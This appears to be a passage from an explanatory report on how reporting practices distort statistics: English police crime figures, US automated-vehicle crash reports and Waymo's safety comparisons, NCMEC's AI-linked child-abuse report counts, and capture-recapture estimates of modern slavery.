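Recorded crime rose by about 44% between the years to March 2015 and March 2026. Dividing by 1.18 to remove the measured improvement in recording leaves a rise of about 23%, so that improvement explains less than half of the increase. Some of the remainder may come from specialist units, whose separate systems the 2014 estimate left out. Police also now record some crimes unnecessarily, about 2.3% of the total according to HMICFRS. New offences and greater willingness to report sexual crimes have also raised the count. Shoplifting itself probably increased, but the survey doesn't measure it because its victims are businesses.

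The explanation is incomplete for violence too. If violence fell by a third, as the survey estimates, and recording improved by 40%, the police count should have fallen by about 6%, but it rose sharply. Part of the reason may be violence that the survey's main estimate misses. From what people told interviewers, the survey estimated that about 72,000 people suffered domestic violence in the year to March 2023. When people answered privately on a computer or tablet, the estimate for domestic abuse involving force was 491,000. If more of these victims went to the police, the police count would rise and the survey's main estimate would barely change.

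The recorded-to-survey ratio has also become harder to interpret. It reached 1.63 in the year to March 2024, and 2.64 for violence, according to ONS's *Exploring diverging trends between the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2024). Police can't record more violence than they hear about, so the two sources must cover different things. ONS therefore removed domestic violence from both sources, added estimates for children and lifted the survey's cap on repeated attacks against the same person. With these changes, the ratio for violence was 0.51 in the year to March 2016 and 1.01 in the year to March 2020.

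The adjusted ratio is good evidence that recording improved, but it is an unreliable measure of how much. It nearly doubled, while the audits found that recording of violence improved by only about a third, from 67% in 2014 to 90% in 2021. Sampling error could account for much of the difference. Without the cap, ONS's estimate of violent incidents in the year to March 2024 is 2.0 million, with a range of 1.1 million to 3.0 million.

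When ONS left violence out of both sources, their trends were similar. The sources therefore differed mainly on violence, which police had recorded least reliably in 2014. This also points to changes in recording. Homicide figures show no sign of a large rise in violence either. Police recorded 499 homicides in the year to March 2026, the fewest since current recording practices began in 2002–03.

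### The figures today

Police-recorded crime has not regained its accreditation, according to the October 2026 edition of ONS's *Crime in England and Wales*. The Crime Survey for England and Wales regained its accreditation in 2024 and has kept it. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2024) said it had more confidence in the police data than before, but wanted further improvements. ONS prefers police figures for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons, and the survey for long-term trends in most other crimes against individuals.

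Changes in recording still cause breaks in the data. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a shoplifter who uses or threatens violence has committed a robbery. Recorded robbery of businesses rose by 91% over the following year, to 29,669. Combining the categories that crimes have moved between is one way to deal with such a change. Shoplifting and business robbery together fell by about 2%.

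The break also affects later comparisons. *Lawless Britain* (Nelson, 2026) reports a 67% rise in business robbery for the year to June 2026. This rise is smaller than the earlier one because the comparison year now includes three months under the clarified rule. If all forces had applied the rule immediately and nothing else had changed, the rise would have shrunk to about 56%. Slow adoption or a real increase in robbery could explain the difference.

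The police fraud figures will soon have a larger break in comparability. Until December 2025, they included only frauds that the public reported directly. A new system also counts suitable reports from Cifas, a fraud-prevention body whose members include businesses. ONS has temporarily stopped publishing the figures while the City of London Police align the old and new data. The survey's fraud estimate doesn't depend on either system, and it rose by 11% in the year to June 2026, to 4.5 million incidents.

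## Crash reports from automated vehicles in the United States

Companies in the United States must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. These reports come closer to a good crime statistic than any other AI record, because they are compulsory, collisions leave physical evidence, and the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Analysts can use those miles to calculate Waymo's crash rate. To calculate a similar rate for chatbots, they would have to guess how much people use them.

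### Who must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies only to the companies it names, now 106 of them, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving in at least some places and conditions. Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road.

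NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current reporting rules. A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, so a driver taking the wheel at the last moment doesn't exempt the company. The duty to report begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

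A legal requirement to report crashes doesn't guarantee full reports. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise did not fully report the crash, and NHTSA later announced a consent order with the company.

### One crash, several reports

The published files can contain several reports of the same crash. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024.

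Some of the extra records were updates to earlier reports, and others came from a second company that also had to report the same crash. General Motors filed a copy of each Cruise report, and Transdev, which handled Waymo's test drivers, did the same for Waymo crashes during supervised driving. NHTSA gives reports of the same incident a shared identifier, but its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the identifier may be wrong or missing when reports lack details such as the vehicle's identification number.

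Teoh and colleagues then excluded 239 incidents because a human was driving, the vehicle wasn't on a public road, or they did not consider the event a crash, as when a parking-gate arm came down on a car. They excluded two more that had no usable description, which left 736 crashes, fewer than half the original number of records.

### The amendments

NHTSA has amended the order three times. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original after six weeks. The second amendment took effect in May 2023 and mostly wrote down what companies were already doing, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The third, in force since 16 June 2025, changed which crashes count. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* compares the old rules with the new ones:

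| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days |
| Airbag deployment | Report in five days | Report in five days |
| Vehicle towed away, automated driving | Report in five days | Report in five days |
| Vehicle towed away, driver assistance | Report in five days | No report |
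| Any other damage, automated driving | Monthly report, however slight the damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle hit something |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both report | One reports, unless the other knows something different |

This mainly removes minor crashes in which someone else hits the automated vehicle, often while it is stopped. NHTSA considered such reports unlikely to reveal defects.

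Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much this could lower a monthly count. In 528 of the 736 crashes they studied, the automated vehicle wasn't the striking vehicle, and they judged the crash too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. If the new rule removed all of these, a fleet that reported 100 crashes a month would report about 28 without driving any differently. The real drop should be smaller, because companies must still report a minor crash if it involves no other vehicle or a pedestrian is hit, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that a light knock can damage an expensive sensor.

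The drop would be larger in records than in crashes, because the amendment also ended most duplicates. At the earlier ratio of 1,692 records to 977 incidents, 100 records would represent about 58 crashes, and removing 72% of those would leave about 16. June 2025 has 15 days under each rule. Recoding old reports under the new rule would give a bridging factor, as for English police records, but many descriptions are too vague about damage to do this precisely.

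Even so, NHTSA expects the totals to grow. It forecasts 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems under the narrower rule, more than three times the number of records Teoh and colleagues found for a period of three and a half years.

### Driver-assistance systems

Robotaxi operators own their cars and fit them with cameras and sensors that record almost everything, so they soon learn of a crash. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners. Some of these cars send crash data to the manufacturer within minutes. Others send nothing, so the manufacturer learns of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for this reason alone.

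Suppose two makers' cars are equally safe, and each maker has 1,000 reportable crashes a year. The first gets automatic data on 90% of them and files 900 reports. The second relies on owners, who report 10%, so it files 100. If the second maker then fits data links to its cars, its count could rise from 100 to 900 without any increase in crashes.

A fair comparison would need both the miles each maker's cars drove with the system on and the share of crashes each maker hears about. NHTSA collects neither. It expects about 3,704 of these crash reports a year from 43 makers, and says that some will file far more than others.

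### From a count to a rate

For Waymo, both parts of the calculation are public. Teoh and colleagues combined its published driverless miles with the crashes that they thought people would, or might, have reported to the police:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 16 | 47 | +194% |
| Driverless miles | 9.12 million | 39.99 million | +338% |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.75 | 1.18 | −33% |
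| 95% interval for the rate | 1.00–2.85 | 0.86–1.56 | |

The number of crashes almost tripled while the rate fell by a third, because the miles more than quadrupled.

The intervals show how much the rates could owe to luck. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

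For 2023, the lower end of the interval is 9.15, the value of m at which 16 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 25.98, the value at which 16 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 9.12 million miles gives 1.00 and 2.85 crashes per million miles.

The two years' intervals overlap, but the better test is an interval for the ratio of the rates. A standard approximation is

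(1.18 / 1.75) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/16 + 1/47))

The interval for the ratio of the two years' crash rates runs from 0.38 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. The rate probably fell, but 63 crashes across the two years are too few to establish that.

Longer records give a clearer answer. Waymo reports that over their first 71.1 million miles, its cars had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. By June 2026 the totals were 271.3 million miles and about 79 such crashes. The rate therefore fell from 0.48 airbag crashes per million miles in the first stretch to 0.22 over the next 200 million miles. The same formula gives a fall of between 27% and 70%, which is too large to explain by chance, although changes in where the cars drove may explain part of it.

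Mileage is still growing quickly. In June, Waymo (2026) published results for 220 million miles driven up to the end of March. Its cars drove about 50 million more miles in the next three months, about the total covered by Teoh and colleagues' study.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that, over those 271.3 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers). It also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

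The Waymo figures come from its reports to NHTSA and include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and exclude freeways. Both sets of figures count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because two cars that hit each other make one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per mile with the lower figure would make Waymo look worse than it is.

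Waymo then adjusts the human rate for injury crashes in two ways. One corrects for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA researchers estimated in 2023 that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The other adjustment gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. Waymo (2025), in its release notes, says that this raised the human injury rate by 29% in data up to July 2024. If it still has that effect, it is possible to work out what the result would be without each adjustment:

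| Human benchmark for injury crashes | Per million miles | Waymo's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Both adjustments | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| No adjustment for neighbourhood | 2.92 | 77% |
| Neither | 1.99 | 66% |

The adjustments matter, but the difference exists without them. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities, so a national estimate may not be accurate for the cities where it operates.

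### Minor crashes and severe ones

Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report even a scratched bumper to NHTSA, while human drivers rarely report such minor damage to the police. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparisons with human drivers therefore depend heavily on which of these crashes the analyst includes.

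Teoh and colleagues tried to solve this by reading each description and asking whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They sorted the answers into yes, maybe and no, and counted "maybe" as yes. Their data make it possible to see how much this choice matters for Waymo's driverless cars between 2021 and 2024:

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
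|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Yes and maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Depending on the comparison, the same cars look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers or about eight times safer. The first row is unfair because it compares every scrape involving the automated cars with only those human crashes that were reported to police. The middle row is the study's published result.

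Raising the human figure to include minor crashes doesn't work well either, because nobody knows how many there are. Waymo's own page gives two estimates of the share of property-damage crashes that people leave unreported, 60% and 69.7%, which mean multiplying police reports by 2.5 and 3.3 respectively. Waymo has stopped comparing property-damage crashes because the 2025 amendment treats hitting and being hit differently, while records of human crashes don't make that distinction.

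Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids most of these problems. An airbag deploys because of the force of the impact, whether or not anyone complains of pain, and the damage is expensive enough that drivers have good reason to report it. NHTSA has required companies to report airbag crashes under both the old and new rules. Some airbag crashes involving human drivers probably still go unreported, but Waymo doesn't correct for them, which makes its cars look worse by comparison.

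Severe outcomes are rare, which makes estimates based on them uncertain. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The Poisson interval for three is 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 271 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes, and even a count half that size could easily be due to chance. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough.

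### Objections and replies

Waymo chose the methods and did the analysis, so independent checks are important. Teoh and colleagues did one, although they still relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. They found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, without correcting the human figures for under-reporting. This agrees with Waymo's result, but the two estimates of the human rate in San Francisco differ widely. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference, since removing it would lower Waymo's figure to about 4.6.

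Geography probably explains much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but it makes the size of the San Francisco result depend on a model of where crashes happen. Measured against the lower human rate, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be 47% lower instead of 90% lower.

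Teoh and colleagues also point out that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in their study, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those caused or may have caused an injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with people on board. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injury as often as the others, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. The same proportional increase would cut Waymo's 82% reduction to about 75%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a strong answer because empty seats can't explain the drop in airbag crashes.

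Another objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it is a low standard. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover. It also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models, and 92% fewer than all human drivers. The comparison with recent models accounts for older cars, but it still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

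Professional drivers would be another benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but its rates ranged from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles across groups. These are far above any police-reported rate, which suggests that they included many minor crashes. Waymo says no public data on professional drivers cover a wide enough range of outcomes.

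Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Restricting the human figures to the same areas answers this concern for the current service. But the comparison gives little evidence of how the cars would perform in snow, since none of the current cities gets much, or on freeways, which it excludes.

### Fleets that do not publish miles

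Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars and 64 involving Waymo's that people would, or might, have reported to the police. Without full mileage figures, it is impossible to tell which company had the lower crash rate. The researchers want NHTSA to require companies to report miles driven by month and location. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order, saying the order was an early-warning system for defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison. It is planning formal regulations to replace the order, so it may consider a mileage requirement again.

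Until then, analysts can compare the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) makes this comparison for every company that files reports. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share of the total shrinks. In Waymo's figures, for example, collisions between vehicles at intersections account for only 8% of its injury crashes, compared with about 40% expected at human rates. The mix can show which types of crash a fleet is relatively good or bad at avoiding, but not how safe the fleet is, because a fleet with twice the human rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as human drivers.

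## Child-abuse reports linked to generative AI

Unlike crash reports, reports of online child abuse linked to generative AI concern different kinds of events depending on which company files them. In 2025, one company's reporting practices multiplied the American total. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) keeps this count. Its CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation that year, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and technology companies filed more than 99% of them. US law requires companies to report such material once they know of it, but doesn't require them to look for it.

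NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives about 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. The 2025 figure has a much bigger problem than the 2023 one, but 2023 is also a poor starting point because NCMEC began tracking such reports only that January and didn't give its reporting form an option to flag files as AI-generated until October.

### Amazon's reports

In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, OpenAI about 75,000, and everyone else about 30,000. The article didn't explain what Amazon's reports contained. A press release for a Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

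Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) gave the explanation in January. Amazon had been scanning images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models. The software computed a code, called a hash, for each file and compared it with the hashes of known abuse material. Amazon removed and reported every match. A company spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. The reports were linked to AI only because Amazon had found the files in training data.

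Most of the matches were also wrong. Amazon had deliberately set its matching software to accept near matches, which catches altered copies but also flags innocent files. In a letter to the Senate, Amazon (2026) said that staff later reviewed 1,098,047 reports from 2025, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671. NCMEC could not have found the errors itself, because the reports included neither the files nor their hashes.

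The confusion was possible because the reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI, and companies use it to mean different things, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. One company may tick it for an image that a model produced, and another for a user's request that its model refused. Amazon ticked it for old material in a training set. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it is working on a more detailed form, but that companies will still decide how much to disclose.

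### The other 400,000

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025. NCMEC sorts most of them by how AI was involved:

| AI's role in the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| User used AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Unclear | 133,000 |
| User uploaded a file and tried to generate material with a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Company found the material in training data | 12,000 |
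| User generated or possessed AI-generated material | 7,000 |
| Other, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

These add up to only about 330,000. The missing reports may belong in the "unclear" row, since EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) lists more than 200,000 reports in that group.

Only the 7,000 reports in the fifth row definitely involve AI-generated material, and they are about 0.5% of the published 1.5 million. NCMEC also gives a figure of 182,000, the sum of the first and third rows, for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material. The number of reports with AI-generated material could be anywhere from 7,000 to 182,000, or higher if many of the unclear reports involve it.

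Companies also leave the AI label off many AI-generated files. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000. The staff's classifications are a better basis for a trend than the companies' checkbox, but NCMEC gives only one total for all three years. Yearly totals and the number of files staff examined each year would help.

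### What the Internet Watch Foundation found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has its own analysts assess images and videos found online. Its figures don't depend on Amazon's scanning or on NCMEC's checkbox. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) announced a 14% rise in AI-generated items in 2025. The change looks very different in other units:

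| Realistic AI-generated material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | About 7,030 (implied) | 4,586 | −35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold |
| Images and videos together | About 7,040 (implied) | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |

The number of images fell by about a third, while the number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. A plausible reason is that AI video tools improved and offenders switched to them. Better detection is unlikely to explain the rise, because the same analysts were already finding thousands of AI-generated images in 2024 but very few videos. But one webpage can hold many videos. IWF found 1,286 videos on 210 webpages in the first half of 2025, according to The Japan Times, so a few large collections could change the total considerably.

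The number of images rose again in 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF found 6,310 in the first six months, 40% more than in all of 2025. The monthly rate was nearly three times as high as in 2025, but 2025 was a low year. The rate was about 80% higher than in 2024.

The realism of the images could make these counts too low. IWF's analysts used to recognise many AI-generated images by their polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says that this no longer worked in 2025 because many looked like ordinary photographs. If analysts mistake more of them for real photographs, the AI count will fall even if the number of AI-generated images doesn't.

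Children's own reports also increased. A British service called Report Remove lets them ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked online. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may come from ordinary editing software, and more children may have heard of the service. As with surveys of deepfake victims, the figure leaves out anyone who doesn't know an image exists.

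Together, these sources make it likely that AI-generated material really increased, but none of them supports an increase as large as the 22-fold rise in NCMEC's total from 2024 to 2025.

### Splitting the change by reporter

An analyst could have spotted the problem with NCMEC's total by checking which companies filed the extra reports. Amazon accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, but other companies' reports also grew very fast. Their exact growth is uncertain because Amazon set up its reporting channel for training data in 2024 and filed 30,759 reports through it that year, which may or may not have carried the AI label. If all of them did, other companies' reports rose from about 36,000 in 2024 to between 330,000 and 400,000 in 2025, or nine- to elevenfold. If none did, the rise was five- or sixfold.

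That appears to conflict with the CyberTipline head's statement to Bloomberg in January 2026 that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". It also casts doubt on Pfefferkorn's conclusion, written before NCMEC released its full-year breakdown, that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated material. But the breakdown doesn't establish a massive increase either, because so few of the reports clearly involve generated material.

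OpenAI filed 947 child-exploitation reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold rise, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. The number of pieces of content reported rose 23-fold, from 3,252 to 74,559, because the average fell from more than three pieces per report to about one. That smaller rise could still reflect more users, new ways to upload images or better detection, as well as more abuse.

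A more systematic method is to follow a fixed panel, which contains only the companies that reported in both periods and looked for abuse in a similar way each time. Here is an invented example with four companies:

| | Year one | Year two | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 400 | 560 | Same in both years |
| Company B | 200 | 340 | Same in both years |
| Company C | 400 | 8,100 | Began scanning training data in year two |
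| Company D | 0 | 1,000 | First reported in year two |
| All companies | 1,000 | 10,000 | |
| Fixed panel (A and B) | 600 | 900 | |

Total reports rise tenfold, while the panel's reports rise by 50%. Of the 9,000 extra reports, 300 come from the panel, 7,700 from C and 1,000 from D. The panel's 50% rise still doesn't measure a change in the rate of harm, because A and B may have gained users.

Each year, NCMEC publishes the total number of reports from each company. To track each company's AI-related reports over time, analysts would also need its AI-related total and the dates on which it changed its detection methods. Companies would have to supply those dates.

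The panel will be especially important for 2026. Amazon says it has greatly reduced its false matches, and the Senate Judiciary Committee says NCMEC has credited eight companies, including Meta, TikTok and Amazon, with significantly improving their reports. If Amazon filed 10,000 reports in 2026 while everyone else's doubled to 800,000, the total would fall by 46%, and a newspaper could report that the problem had halved.

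Tracking a fixed panel of companies doesn't remove the effect of a rule change that applies to all of them. The REPORT Act of 2024 required platforms to report child sex trafficking, as they already had to do for abuse material. Their trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). A fixed panel would have shown this twelvefold rise even if the same companies had filed all the reports in both years. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and thinks the new figure is closer to the real amount of trafficking.

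### When police forces stopped reporting

American crime statistics had the opposite problem in 2021, when many police forces stopped reporting. Until then, forces could send the FBI monthly totals for each type of crime. From January 2021 the FBI accepted only a detailed record of each incident, which many forces' computer systems couldn't yet produce, so it had to estimate much of its 2021 total. The FBI accepted the old format again for 2022.

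Adding up only the reports that arrived would have made crime appear to fall sharply. Suppose all police forces recorded a total of 1,000,000 crimes in the first year. In the second year, the forces that had recorded 650,000 of those crimes report 676,000, and the others send no data. The raw total falls by 32%, even though recorded crime rose by 4% among the forces that reported in both years.

Even that 4% could be wrong, because the missing forces may differ from the rest. If crime rose by 10% in their areas, the national rise would be about 6%. Statisticians can reduce this error by estimating each missing force's crimes from similar forces, since they know which forces are missing and how many people each one serves.

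NCMEC has much less information. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to the CyberTipline, but just over 300 did so in 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to report or may not have looked. Amazon found 4,376 genuine files only because it scanned billions, and nobody could have estimated that count from its number of users.

### What the panel leaves out

A fixed panel can also miss real harm because it excludes every new reporter. If D in the invented example is an image-generating app that launched in year two, all 1,000 of its reports concern new activity, and the combined total for A, B and D rises from 600 to 1,900, more than threefold. If the app is older and the company only started looking for abuse in year two, much of the abuse was probably there in year one, and the panel's 50% rise may be about right.

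This matters more for AI than for burglary because new AI companies appear far more often than new police forces, and offenders can move to whichever tool has the weakest safeguards. A panel of companies that reported in 2023 would leave out most of the tools launched since. It could even show a fall in reports if offenders left those companies for newer ones.

Analysts can limit this loss by renewing the panel every year. They can add D in year three, once they have two years of its reports to compare. Suppose A and B together go from 900 reports in year two to 990 in year three, while D goes from 1,000 to 1,800. Reports from the renewed panel then rise 47%, from 1,900 to 2,790, while reports from A and B alone rise 10%. Multiplying the two yearly growth factors, 1.5 and 1.47, gives a rise of about 120% since year one. This still leaves out D's first 1,000 reports, so analysts should publish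 those separately, with the app's launch date.

Some new reporters could also estimate how many reports they would have filed in earlier years. If D had kept its uploads from year one, it could run its new detection software on them. Amazon could similarly apply its 2026 settings to the data it scanned in 2025, which would show how much of any fall in its reports came from the new settings.

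## Estimating what every list missed: from modern slavery to AI incidents

A fixed panel can show whether reports rose among companies that were already looking for abuse, but it can't estimate the harm that nobody reported. Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the number of missing incidents from the overlap between lists. When two people search separately for incidents, the less their lists overlap, the more incidents they have probably both missed.

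### Two lists

Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains the idea with a fish pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, then catches another 100 and finds that 20 are marked. The first catch seems to have included 20% of the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 500.

For incidents, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers on two lists, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. The share of the second list that also appears on the first is an estimate of the first list's capture probability:

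m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

This formula is unreliable when the overlap is small. With lists of 20 and 30 and an overlap of two, it gives 300. One match fewer would double that to 600, while one match more would lower it only to 200. Lucky and unlucky draws therefore don't balance out, and the estimate is too high on average. With no overlap, the formula gives no answer at all. Chapman's correction removes most of this bias:

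N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the pond it gives 485 fish instead of 500. For the two short lists it gives 216 instead of 300.

Both formulas depend on four assumptions. The population must be closed, which for incidents means that both lists draw on the same kinds of event from the same period. The analyst must match every event that is on both lists, without matching different events. The lists must be independent, so that being on one doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. Finally, on at least one of the lists, all events must have the same chance of capture.

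These conditions don't require large lists or diligent editors. If the second list's editor takes three months off and misses a random quarter of the events, both n₂ and m fall by about a quarter, so the estimate stays about the same, whereas a raw count would fall with the editor's effort.

Unequal chances of being listed are harder to deal with. Suppose there were 1,000 conspicuous incidents, each with a 40% chance of getting onto each list, and 1,000 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each list would have about 500 incidents, with about 170 on both, and the formula would estimate a total of about 1,470 instead of 2,000. The conspicuous incidents increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the coverage look better than it is. Estimating the two groups separately solves the problem here, since 400 × 400 / 160 and 100 × 100 / 10 both give 1,000. But this works only if the analyst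 knows which features make an incident conspicuous.

### Three lists or more

With a third list, an analyst can measure some of the dependence between the other two. In this invented example, lists A and B share sources, while list C collects events in its own way:

| | On list C | Not on list C |
|---|---|---|
| On both A and B | 20 | 80 |
| On A but not B | 20 | 80 |
| On B but not A | 30 | 120 |
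| On neither A nor B | 330 | ? |

List A has 200 events, list B has 250, and 100 are on both, so the two-list formula gives a total of 500. That is too low, because the three lists together already have 680 events.

The first column shows how strongly A and B are linked. Among events on C, the odds of being on A are 20 to 30 for those on B and 20 to 330 for those not on B, so the first odds are 11 times the second. Among events not on C, the odds are 80 to 120 for those on B and 80 to the missing number for those not on B. If the link is equally strong there, the first odds are again 11 times the second, which makes the missing number 1,320 and the total 2,000.

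Statisticians usually write this as a log-linear model, in which a, b and c equal one for events on that list and zero for events that are not:

log(expected count) = μ + α₁a + α₂b + α₃c + β₁ab + β₂ac + β₃bc + γabc

The α terms let the lists differ in size, and the β terms let each pair of lists be linked. The last term, γ, lets the link between A and B depend on whether an event is on C. The model has eight unknowns but only seven observed counts, so analysts set γ to zero.

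No data can test that choice. If the link between A and B were twice as strong among events not on C as among events on C, 2,640 events would be missing, and if it were half as strong, 660 would be. The seven observed counts would not change in either case. With five lists, analysts have 31 observed combinations and can test many of the simpler links, but to test the interaction among all five they would still need the number of events on no list, which nobody can observe.

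Unequal chances of capture generally produce a link between all the lists at once, although a defence of the assumption is that such a link is less likely than one between two lists. In *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, Binette and Steorts (2021) calculated that when people differ moderately in how likely they are to appear on any list, and three-quarters of them appear on none, the estimates are about half the true total. Adding a third list to the first two reduced the error considerably, but adding three more made almost no further difference.

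### Modern slavery in Britain

The method's best-known recent use in Britain concerns modern slavery, which covers forced labour, forced sexual exploitation and other situations that people can't leave because of threats, violence or deception. Victim surveys are of little use here because many victims are under someone's control or afraid to come forward. In 2013 the National Crime Agency combined reports from several kinds of organisation and counted 2,744 potential victims. Silverman, then the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, used the overlaps between those reports to estimate how many victims were missing from all of them.

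He sorted the cases into five lists, from local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, the police (including the National Crime Agency), government agencies, and the public. Only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list. Applying the two-list formula to different pairs in his data shows how much dependence matters:

| Pair of lists | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total |
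|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 94 | 567 | 18 | 2,960 |
| Police and government agencies | 1,169 | 807 | 81 | 11,650 |
| Charities and government agencies | 567 | 807 | 25 | 18,300 |
| Police and the public | 1,169 | 336 | 11 | 35,700 |

The highest estimate is twelve times the lowest. Silverman also found that local authorities and charities had more cases in common than independent lists would, which he thought might reflect referrals between them. Charities and government agencies had fewer in common, perhaps because some charities were reluctant to share information with the state. Reports from the public often lacked details, which may have made them harder to match.

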